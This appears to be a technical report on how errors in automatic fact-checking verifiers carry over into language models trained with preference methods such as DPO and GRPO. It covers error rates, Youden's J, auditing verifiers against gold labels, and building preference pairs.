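# How Fact-Checker Errors Carry Over into Language Models Trained on Preference Data

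## What the verifier does in preference training, and how its errors are counted

A large language model learns to write fluently by predicting text piece by piece, but this training does not reliably teach it to separate true statements from false ones. Developers therefore add preference training, in which they collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better response in each pair, and adjust the model to favour responses like it. When the aim is factual accuracy, the better response is the one with the smaller share of false statements. People can check this by hand, but *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) put the cost at 4 dollars per machine-written biography, and a training set needs thousands of responses. Developers often use a verifier instead, an automatic system that judges whether a claim is supported, usually by retrieving documents and asking a language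 model to compare the claim with them. Verifiers sometimes accept unsupported claims and reject supported ones, and the training procedure treats these wrong verdicts the same way as correct ones.

### From sampled responses to a trained policy

The model being trained is called the policy because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several responses from the policy to each prompt, such as a request for a short biography. They scored each response by the share of its claims that a verifier accepted. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, they labelled the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected", and discarded ties. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in their biography training set could supply up to 13,320 preference pairs without human labels.

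The last step is to optimise the policy on these pairs. Tian and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which adjusts the policy to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad\text{where}\quad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

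Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the chosen response (the winner) and *y_l* the rejected one (the loser). 𝒟 is the set of preference pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over those pairs. π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy assigns to response *y* with its current parameters θ, and π_ref is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, normally the policy before this stage. So *h*(*y*) is positive if the policy now gives response *y* a higher probability than the reference does, and negative if lower. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference. Before the first update the two models are identical, so *h* is zero for every response and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected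 one, with β at 0.1, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63.

The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one response beats another is σ of the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, for the policy that best trades off reward against distance from the reference, the reward equals β log(π_θ/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the two responses' rewards, so training doesn't require a separate reward model.

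The DPO loss uses only the order of the verifier's scores, so it treats a pair scored 0.81 and 0.80 the same as a pair scored 0.95 and 0.30. Verifier errors that preserve the order therefore do not affect DPO. When an error reverses the order, each update on that pair raises the probability of the less factual response and lowers that of the more factual one. The update is larger when the policy's ranking disagrees with the label, so a policy that has begun to rank a mislabelled pair correctly gets a stronger push in the wrong direction.

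DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas in online reinforcement learning the verifier scores new responses as the policy learns. The usual online method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy produces a group of responses to each prompt, and the verifier scores them. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, for example, have an average of 0.7 and give advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one, then the policy produces a new group. GRPO uses the group's average as the baseline, so it doesn't need a second network to predict how good a response ought to be. Some versions omit the division, including the one that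 Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) applied to long factual answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

### How a verifier scores a response

The verifier might receive this biography of an invented botanist: "Ilse Marten (born 1902) was a botanist from Leiden. She taught at a girls' school in Delft, published a catalogue of Javanese mosses in 1938 and died in Utrecht." It first splits the text into claims short enough to check individually. It then searches for documents relevant to each claim, and a language model compares the claim with those documents and accepts or rejects it. The score is the number of accepted claims divided by the total number of claims.

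| Claim | In fact | What the search returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marten was a botanist | True | An encyclopedia entry on her | Accept |
| She came from Leiden | True | The same entry | Accept |
| Her birth year was 1902 | False (1904) | A page on a namesake born in 1902 | Accept |
| She taught at a girls' school in Delft | True | A history of the school | Accept |
| She published a catalogue of Javanese mosses in 1938 | True | Nothing about the catalogue | Reject |
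| She died in Utrecht | False (The Hague) | An obituary | Reject |

Four of the six claims are true. The verifier wrongly rejects one of them and wrongly accepts one false claim, so it still accepts four claims and the score is exactly right. Min and colleagues saw the same effect with real verifiers. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller verifier built on the Llama model, but it mostly erred by accepting false claims, and for text from two of the three models they tested, the smaller verifier's average score was closer to the true average. An accurate average is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will rank two particular responses correctly.

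Much depends on how the verifier first splits a passage into claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that an earlier system had split a passage about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on St Helena, into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. Trivial claims like this are easy to accept, and each counts as much as a substantive one. Their own system, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly settle, uses each one as a Google query, and gives the judging model up to ten results. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Yu (2026), in *EAVer*, describes splitting, searching and verifying as the common design, and proposes a verifier that groups related claims so they can share evidence.

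A verifier can reject a claim without finding evidence that it is false. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, which supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for 135. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so most of its rejections probably mean that the search found too little evidence. Min and colleagues, whose verifier used only Wikipedia, searched the wider web for evidence on 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for 3. Counting a verifier's errors therefore requires a more reliable standard than the verifier's own evidence. That standard is the gold label, a verdict from careful human checking or from known ground truth.

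### False positives, false negatives and Youden's J

A positive, in what follows, is always an accepted claim. A false positive is a false claim that the verifier accepts, like Marten's birth year, and a false negative is a true claim that it rejects, like her catalogue of mosses. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of false claims that the verifier accepts; the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of true claims that it rejects. Published rates vary widely, so the worked examples all use one invented verifier with an FPR of 0.20 and an FNR of 0.15. Given 1,000 claims of which 700 are true, it would on average produce these counts:

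| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 595 | 105 (false negatives) | 700 |
| False claims | 60 (false positives) | 240 | 300 |

Each rate has a row total as its denominator, so the FPR is 60/300 and the FNR is 105/700. The FPR is easily confused with the share of accepted claims that are false, which here is 60 out of 655, or 9%. That share depends on how many of the claims are true. If only 300 of the 1,000 claims were true, the same verifier, with the same error rates, would accept 255 true claims and 140 false ones, so 35% of the claims it accepted would be false.

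Youden's J combines the two rates into one number:

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

The invented verifier has a J of 0.65. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe J as a verifier's net discriminative power. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts true and false claims equally often, such as one that accepts everything. A negative J means the verifier accepts false claims at a higher rate than true ones.

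The reason to care about J comes from a short calculation. Let *t* be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and let *v* be 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. For a false claim the average of *v* is the FPR. For a true claim it is 1 − FNR, which equals FPR + J. One expression covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid t] = \mathrm{FPR} + J \times t$$

When the score is averaged over all the claims in a response, *t* becomes *T*, the true share of correct claims, so the response's expected score is FPR + J × *T*. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses this relation for training rewards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same linear relation for benchmark scores.

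The invented verifier gives a response with no true claims an average score of 0.20, and a response with only true claims 0.85. On average, it scores responses too high when fewer than about 57% of their claims are true (the FPR divided by the sum of the two error rates) and too low when more are. For training, the difference between two responses' scores matters more than the scores themselves. If 90% of the claims in one response are true and 60% in another, their expected scores are 0.785 and 0.59. The true difference of 30 points shrinks to 19.5, which is J times 30. The FPR adds the same 0.20 to both scores, so that amount cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Subtracting the group average in GRPO removes it in the same way. These are averages, so in any single pair the worse response can still score higher by chance.

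All of this assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the claim is true, which may not hold for real verifiers. Suppose one response is written in a style that doubles the verifier's FPR to 0.40. With 60% of its claims true, it would score 0.67 on average, higher than the 0.655 for an ordinary response with 70% true. There are also signs that error rates are not constant in practice. After Tian and colleagues trained a model to answer medical questions, its automatic score rose by 27.2 points, from 53.4% to 80.6%, while its accuracy according to human raters rose by 17.6 points, from 66.2% to 83.8%. J cannot exceed 1, so if the verifier's error rates were fixed, the automatic score could not rise by more than the real accuracy, sampling noise aside. Either the error rates changed along with the responses or the raters and the verifier were counting different things, but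 this comparison cannot show which.

### When "positive" means the opposite

Papers differ on which verdict they call positive. Rad and colleagues, Gupta and Joshi, and Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat acceptance as the positive. Researchers who think of the verifier as an alarm tend to treat a detected error as the positive instead. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies language models that judge transaction agents, uses "false negative" for a defect that the judge missed, which is a false positive in this report. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, call a mistaken warning about a claim a false positive, which is a false negative in this report if the claim is true. Min and colleagues likewise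 treat "not supported" as the positive class when they grade verdicts claim by claim.

Converting between the two conventions swaps the two rates. Under the alarm convention, the invented verifier has an FPR of 0.15 and an FNR of 0.20. J stays at 0.65 because it depends only on the sum of the rates, but a reader who assumes the wrong convention would expect the wrong kind of damage in training.

### Right verdicts on the wrong quantity

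Factuality training can fail even when the verifier makes no errors. Factual precision, the share of a response's claims that are true, does not account for how much the response contains. A reply with three claims, all true, has a precision of 1.00, while one with twenty claims, nineteen of them true, has 0.95. A perfect verifier, with J equal to 1, would therefore mark the three-claim reply as chosen. A better search engine or judging model would not change that, because the fault is in the objective. Min and colleagues noted this limitation in their own measure, using the example of a biography of Mary I of England that scores well on precision but never mentions how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

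VeriScore addresses this problem by also measuring recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target number *K*, capped at 1. Its final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If *K* is 20, the three-claim reply drops to 0.26 and the longer one keeps 0.95. But an answer can still be precise and detailed without being useful, as in an early experiment by Chen and colleagues. Asked who Leon Wildes is, their model called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. When the same team rewarded precision alone, average precision across six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a language model judging overall quality preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for relevance raised that figure to 54.4% and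 lowered precision by 1.6 points.

One can tell the two kinds of failure apart by replacing the verdicts with gold labels and rescoring the same responses. The verifier was at fault if the preference changes, and the objective was at fault if the worse response still wins. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction between wrong verdicts and wrong criteria, and note that a better judge fixes only wrong verdicts. They review a study of medical answers in which a strong judge showed no increase in wrongly credited criteria during training, but judges without the scoring rubric still preferred the base model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

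## Choosing a verifier and measuring its error rates

Benchmarks usually rank verifiers by accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold label. Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a verifier for training because it depends heavily on the share of test claims that are true. If 90% are true, a verifier that accepts everything has an accuracy of 90% but a J of 0. The invented verifier, with its FPR of 0.20 and FNR of 0.15, has a lower accuracy, 84.5%, but a J of 0.65. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. The paper's fact-checker labelled 65% of 100 claims correctly, but answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66%.

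Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, removes this distortion. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, it equals (1 + J)/2, so it ranks verifiers exactly as J does. But neither number distinguishes false positives from false negatives, so an audit has to estimate the FPR and the FNR separately.

### Auditing the verifier on the policy's own claims

To audit the verifier, the developer samples prompts from the training set and generates responses with the policy that is about to be trained, using the settings that will later produce the preference pairs. The developer then runs the verifier on these responses and draws claims at random from its output. Claims from other models are a weaker substitute because their mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. False claims made by altering true ones are easy to produce and come with known labels, but they have the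 same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite an FPR of 2.0% and an FNR of 39.2% for the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM, but the wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions. The model might accept a policy's own mistakes more often.

The next step is to collect gold labels, which is the expensive part. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) spent about $7.50 per claim to label 1,913 claims. Eleven models had written the claims in answer to questions about misinformation on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators independently judged each claim using the same candidate web pages, from 1,397 domains the researchers had approved in advance, and recorded the passage that settled it. Each label holds as of a stated date. If one annotator found decisive evidence and another found none, the decisive label won. Two more annotators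 later relabelled 50 claims from the recorded passages, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. This shows that people read the passages consistently, but not whether the first annotators missed a better passage.

Annotators should work without seeing the verifier's verdicts and be free to search beyond its evidence. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) did the first in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, where two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They chose to judge only whether the displayed search results supported each claim. This kind of audit tests the judging model but not the search. If the search misses the document that would confirm a true claim, the annotator and the verifier both mark the claim unsupported, and the audit counts this as a correct rejection. Even when judging from the displayed results, the two annotators agreed on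 only 78% of the claims they both labelled.

The FPR is often harder to estimate than the FNR because false claims are often scarce. Suppose the developer labels 300 randomly drawn claims and 90% are true. If the verifier accepts 6 of the 30 false claims, the estimated FPR is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 37%. If it rejects 40 of the 270 true claims, the interval for the FNR is narrower, at 11% to 20%. Narrowing the FPR interval to 16–25% would take about 300 false claims. The developer would have to label about 3,000 random claims to find that many, which would cost $22,500 at the price Niwa and colleagues paid. Labelling equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims hardly helps. Every false positive is an accepted claim, but at this base rate only about one accepted claim in forty is false, so the developer still has to check many accepted claims to find enough false ones.

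These intervals treat the claims as independent, but claims from one response often share a subject and documents. The usual remedy is a bootstrap over whole prompts. The developer draws prompts with replacement, recomputes both rates from all their claims, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results. Niwa and colleagues resampled whole questions, and Pavlíček and colleagues resampled families of related claims. Amatya and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing at most one claim from each response.

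The two rates then need to be broken down, at least by topic, rarity of subject and type of claim. Rarity can matter a great deal. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) presents an encyclopedia that language models write by following links outward from a starting subject, and audits 20,092 of its claims. The share of claims that the audit confirmed fell from 94.0% to 56.0% as the articles moved further from the starting subject. The share it found false stayed under 2%, so more than 42% of the claims in the furthest articles were unverifiable. *LLMPEDIA* attributes the drop to missing evidence rather than more false statements, but some of the unverifiable claims could well be false. Either way, a verifier that rejects whatever it cannot confirm would reject over two fifths of the claims about these obscure subjects.

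A verifier's accuracy also depends on the type of claim. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, by 3.6 to 12.4 points, although the gap was statistically significant for only three of them. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a multilingual study, found more errors on claims worded as factual statements than on claims worded as opinions, and weak results in underrepresented languages. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that MiniCheck, a small model fine-tuned for fact verification, fell well behind larger models on claims that need complex reasoning. Each subgroup has its own interval, and ten false claims are too few to estimate a subgroup's FPR precisely, so it is better to choose a few subgroups before sampling and draw enough claims for each.

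### The same error rates at two base rates

People often judge a verifier by reading through its rejections and counting the mistakes. Like the share of accepted claims that are false, the share of rejections that are wrong depends on how many claims are true. For 1,000 claims, the invented verifier would on average produce these results:

| | 60% of claims true | 90% of claims true |
|---|---|---|
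| True claims accepted | 510 | 765 |
| True claims rejected | 90 | 135 |
| False claims accepted | 80 | 20 |
| False claims rejected | 320 | 80 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 22% | 63% |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 14% | 2.5% |

The FPR and FNR are the same in both columns. Once more than about 84% of the claims are true, most of the verifier's rejections are mistakes. As the policy improves, someone who inspects only rejections might conclude that the verifier has become worse, while someone who inspects only accepted claims might conclude that it has become much better.

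In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected, counting only claims on which both annotators agreed. The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so estimating the error rates requires weighting the two groups by their real sizes. In biographies by the untrained model, VeriScore accepted 12.0 of the 27.6 claims in an average response. Out of 1,000 such claims, it would accept about 435, 13 of them wrongly, and reject about 565, 198 of them wrongly. That gives an FPR of roughly 3% and an FNR of roughly 32%. The calculation is rough, since the audit pooled two kinds of prompt and six models, and the agreed claims were probably the easier ones. It still suggests that VeriScore errs mostly by wrongly rejecting claims, at least when the standard is support in the displayed evidence.

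### Where the errors enter

Claim extraction can distort a score before the verifier judges anything. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. It sometimes listed near-duplicates, and from an answer about the singer Mindy Smith it extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported. The two annotators agreed that 24 of the 300 audited claims were not claims. Duplicates and empty claims usually raise the score. A false statement that the extractor skips has the same effect as a false positive, because the response isn't penalized for it, and an audit that starts from the extracted list will never find it. Extraction can also lower the score. A fragment such as "she moved there in 1951" is usually rejected, because no search can settle it unless "she" is identified.

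Retrieval misses, where the verifier fails to find the document that would settle a claim, mainly produce false negatives. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, measured precision fell by about twenty points for every method that wrote long answers. The articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

Finding more documents can also create errors. Pavlíček and colleagues first gave their fact-checker small stores of passages selected by human annotators, then repeated the test with the full collections. On two benchmarks built from Wikipedia, FEVER and FEVER 2.0, using the full encyclopedia made almost no difference to the results for claims that had decisive evidence. But of the 65 claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes, the fact-checker labelled 49 correctly with the small stores and only 14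 with all of Wikipedia. With the full encyclopedia, it found pages about the right subject and gave a decisive verdict on 48 of the 65 claims, accepting a claim without adequate evidence whenever it answered "supported".

Outdated and ambiguous sources can lead a verifier to accept false claims or reject true ones. An old page can confirm a claim that is no longer true or appear to contradict one that has recently become true. The first error is likely when the policy learned from pages of the same age. In the benchmark by Niwa and colleagues, 46% of the questions have answers that can change over time. Adding the reference date to the prompt had a statistically significant effect on only three of six models, so a date alone does not reliably solve the problem. *EAVer* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ambiguous page about Einstein that may mention both the 1921 Nobel Prize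 and its presentation in 1922. A verifier can easily take the wrong year.

The judging model also has its own biases, and the prompt can strengthen them. Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4, an open Japanese model, each claim and the passage that settled it, and the model marked 54% of the claims as supported. When they added the original question and the full response, that share rose to 93%, even though they instructed the model to judge only the claim. Annotators had found support for only 53% of the claims, so the model must have accepted at least about 84% of the unsupported ones. Three other open models also lost much of their accuracy with the added context, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost far less. For models that lose this much accuracy, a developer should resolve pronouns and missing names during extraction and then give the judge the claim without the surrounding answer.

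Other judges tend to reject claims. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence for 215 claims whose reference labels were either "supported" or "refuted". The models answered "not enough information" for between 8% and 38% of them. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) identifies wording as one cause. On ClimateCheck, a benchmark whose claims include slang and hashtags, systems often failed to connect an informal paraphrase with the formal scientific text that settled it, and answered that there was not enough evidence.

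Some of these mistakes disappear when the verifier's output is reduced to acceptance or rejection. A refuted claim is still correctly rejected if the judge answers "not enough information". With the small stores, the fact-checker that Pavlíček and colleagues tested gave this answer for 23 AVeriTeC claims with a decisive label, but 19 of those were refuted, so only 4 would count as false negatives. *LLMpedia* (2026), an earlier paper with almost the same title as the encyclopedia audit, found that people and the judging model disagreed most often about whether evidence contradicted a claim or failed to mention it. This disagreement doesn't matter for preference training because both labels lead to rejection.

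Rules applied after the judge can reduce one type of error but increase the other. For the FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the judge reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted the claim but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A rule that compares the verdict with the judge's assessment of each passage detected the contradiction and withdrew the verdict, which prevents a false positive in a two-way scheme. Another rule required a second check for claims containing reporting words such as "declared". It withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct, and in one case treated the noun "states" as a verb. Even with random sampling switched off, running the same 293 requests again changed 20 verdicts. An audit should therefore include at least one repeat run to show how much of the measured error comes from verdicts changing between runs.

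### Mistakes in the gold labels

Gold labels also contain errors, which can have a surprisingly large effect on the measured FPR. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims are true and the annotators mislabel 5% of the claims in each class, independently of the verifier. They mark 45 true claims as false and 5 false claims as true, so almost a third of the 140 claims labelled false are actually true. The invented verifier would accept about 57 of the 140, and its measured FPR would be 41% instead of 20%. The measured FNR would barely change, from 15.0% to 15.4%, because only 5 of the 860 claims labelled true are actually false.

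If the annotators and the verifier make the same mistakes, the verifier's measured error rate will be too low. For example, when both rely on the same outdated page, their shared error counts as agreement.

Label quality can affect the choice of verifier. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous examples changed the ranking of ten systems. *Verify with Caution* (2025) suggests finding suspect labels by looking for claims on which a strong verifier disagrees with the human verdict. This saves work, but rechecking only those claims biases the result in the verifier's favor, because each correction can only turn a disagreement into an agreement. The developer should also recheck a random sample of claims on which the verifier and the annotators agreed. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* uses three categories that suit such a review: model errors,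 annotation mistakes, and debatable cases that the guidelines don't settle. Its annotators were language models, however, so they might make the same mistakes as the systems under review.

### Published error rates and EAVer

Zheng and colleagues measured the false support rate of 14 systems on two sets of long answers. This rate is the share of unsupported claims that a system marks as supported, and it corresponds to the FPR. The table shows seven of the systems. FActScore, from 2023, and SAFE, a 2024 pipeline that searches Google several times for each claim, now serve mainly as baselines. The first column gives results on the test set of VeriFastScore, a faster relative of VeriScore that extracts and checks claims with one fine-tuned model. The second gives results on FaStFact-Bench, which human annotators labelled.

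| System | False support rate, VeriFastScore test set | False support rate, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 74.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 68.8% | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| FActScore | 56.6% | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 55.5% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 41.6% | 35.9% |

All 14 systems have a higher rate than the hypothetical verifier's 20%. As in VeriScore, "unsupported" includes inconclusive claims, so these systems may accept a smaller share of the claims that are actually false. Zheng and colleagues scored only claims that they could match to a gold claim by similar wording, so systems that split a response differently were tested on somewhat different claims.

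VeriScore's rate of 50–55% is far above the 3% that follows from the audit by Amatya and colleagues. The two studies used different claims and standards. Amatya and colleagues counted only claims on which two annotators agreed after reading the search results, which probably removed many hard cases. Mistaken gold labels could also have raised the rates that Zheng and colleagues measured. Finding out how much each factor contributes would require auditing the same claims in both ways. A developer who took either figure from the literature could be wrong about their own verifier by a factor of more than ten.

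In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues introduced EAVer, a system designed to keep the false support rate low. A single model lists the claims in a response, groups those about the same subject, and rates its confidence in each. If its confidence is high for the whole group, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches once for the group, writes a short note on the evidence, and uses the note to judge all the group's claims. The researchers trained it on 1,447 worked examples that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the gold labels. This training reduced the Qwen3-8B version's false support rate on FaStFact-Bench from 89.7% to 35.9%.

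The optional second stage trains the verifier itself with DPO. The researchers collected cases in which EAVer had found sufficient evidence but still given a wrong verdict. The original output became the rejected response, and a copy with only the verdicts corrected became the chosen one. This produced 794 pairs with identical claims, searches and notes, and the loss counted only the words that state the verdict. Ordinary pairs would also differ in length, search and phrasing, so training could reward any of these by accident. 405 of the pairs fix false acceptances and 389 fix false rejections. If they had all fixed false acceptances, the model could have learned to reject claims whenever it was unsure.

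For the version based on Qwen2.5-7B, the second stage lowered the false support rate on the VeriFastScore test set from 38.5% to 34.2%. Macro-F1, a score that gives the supported and unsupported classes equal weight, rose from 71.8 to 72.3. When two versions have similar macro-F1, Zheng and colleagues prefer the one that accepts fewer unsupported claims. But they do not report the FNR, so readers can't calculate J from the published results. A verifier that rejected everything would have a false support rate of zero, so a developer considering EAVer as a training signal would still need to measure how often it rejects true claims.

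### Error rates change with the generator

An audit measures the verifier's error rates on one model's responses, but training changes that model, so the error rates could change too. The clearest evidence for this comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judged one another's answers. The judges did not see the correct answers and had no search tool. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. J equals the catch rate minus the FNR, so it was at most 0.17 on the stronger model's solutions.

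Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes, while strong models build a consistent argument on an early mistake. A separate model that searched the solutions for surface errors found fewer in those from stronger models.

False negatives depended more on the difficulty of the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges in this study rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they sometimes rejected a correct solution because their own was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this mistake in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems.

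It is uncertain how far this applies to verifiers that retrieve documents. A wrong birth year is just as easy to look up when a stronger model wrote it, and a verifier with the right page doesn't have to work out the answer. But training may first remove the errors that are easy to detect, leaving those for which the documents are inconclusive. Zhou and colleagues also compared different models, not one model at successive stages of training. The wider claim is that a verifier's errors shift as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi treat this as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference to check against, and they recommend measuring both error rates, with intervals, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

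The second audit is necessary because routine checks can miss the change. Suppose the share of the policy's claims that are true rises from 60% to 90% while the invented verifier's FPR doubles to 0.40. Only 5% of accepted claims would be false, compared with 14% at the start. The verifier would appear to have improved in a spot check of accepted claims, even though its J had fallen from 0.65 to 0.45.

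## Turning claim verdicts into preference pairs

DPO uses only the finished preference pairs, so the rules for building them determine how many of the verifier's errors reach the policy. The developer has to decide whose responses to pair, how to score them, which pairs to keep, and whether to relabel or drop a pair when the verifier disagrees with an existing label.

### Whose responses to pair

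Most developers follow Tian and colleagues, whose 2023 method later papers call FactTune, and pair responses from the model they are about to train. The chosen response can then be no better than what the policy already produces. One way around this limit is to give the model documents while it writes the chosen responses. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tried this in a pilot study with a small Llama-2 model and about 500 people's biographies. With retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt, the pretrained model had a FActScore (the share of claims that Min and colleagues' verifier accepts) of 55.4%, against 39.1% without them. The retrieved passages made the responses more factual, but training on them made the model less so:

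| Training | FActScore | Accepted claims per biography | Claims not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| The same, then DPO on its own responses, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Fine-tuning on retrieval-augmented biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, then DPO with retrieval-augmented responses chosen and its own rejected | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

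Most of the labels behind the 23.5% were probably correct, since the chosen responses were far more factual on average. Lin and colleagues attribute the result to facts in the chosen responses that the model did not know. Suppose a retrieved passage leads to the sentence "She joined the botanical garden at Bogor in 1931." DPO raises the probability of that sentence, but the fact is useless for anyone else's biography. The habit of naming an employer and a year does carry over to other people, and without documents the model has to guess both. DPO barely changed the number of accepted claims but added about eleven per biography that the verifier did not accept, which fits this explanation.

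Another possible cause is that the two responses in each pair came from different prompts. The responses would then differ in wording, detail and length as well as in truth, and DPO can reduce its loss by learning any of these differences. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, favour this explanation. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, adding a reference document to the prompt only for the chosen responses. The share of correct sentences fell from 49.2% before training to 39.4%, and the model wrote more than twice as many sentences. With the model's own responses on both sides, all written without documents, the share rose to 77.5%. With another model's responses on both sides, also written without documents, it rose to 59.4%. Unfamiliar responses therefore helped less than the model's own, but only the one-sided use of documents lowered the share. This does not rule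 out the first explanation, because a model's knowledge probably overlaps far more with another language model's than with the contents of a retrieved document.

A third approach repairs the policy's own responses. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked the policy whether each unsupported claim was true. If it answered "unknown", they deleted the claim, and otherwise they corrected it. The trained model reached 65.4% factual precision, compared with 64.4% when they corrected every false claim. Lin and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, but one point on 100 test biographies is weak evidence. Further rounds of revision continued to make the training responses more factual, but the trained model stopped improving after the third.

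When the chosen response comes from a document, the developer should also check that the rejected one is wrong. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses a judge to score the factual agreement between the two responses from 0 to 1, and counts the rejected response as wrong if the score is below 0.5. For questions about a single fact, the judge needs only the two responses. For questions about causes or motives, it compares the rejected response with the source document, because a different answer may also be correct. If few rejected responses are wrong, the pairs mostly teach the model the style of the chosen responses.

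### Scoring the responses

Tian and colleagues scored responses in two ways. The retrieval-based method, FActScore, checks each claim against the subject's Wikipedia article. The retrieval-free method uses a model's confidence in each claim. GPT-3.5 first turns the claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?" A small Llama model answers the question 20 times, and a program groups equivalent answers. If 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the claim's maximum confidence is 0.70. Its expected confidence is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, which is the chance that two random answers agree. The response's score is the average confidence over its claims.

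Both confidence scores depend on the question and ignore the answer that the response gave. A biography that gives 1953 receives the same credit as one that gives 1955. The resulting pairs teach the policy to choose subjects on which it is confident, and they cannot correct a mistake that it makes consistently. Even so, they help. In the conference version of the paper, Tian and colleagues report these results for Llama-2:

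| Training | Biographies, share correct | Correct facts per biography | Medical answers, share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 68.7% | 13.5 | 62.7% |
| DPO, retrieval-based pairs | 88.0% | 19.3 | 80.9% |
| DPO, maximum-confidence pairs | 78.3% | 11.7 | 70.6% |
| DPO, expected-confidence pairs | 79.7% | 12.7 | 71.0% |

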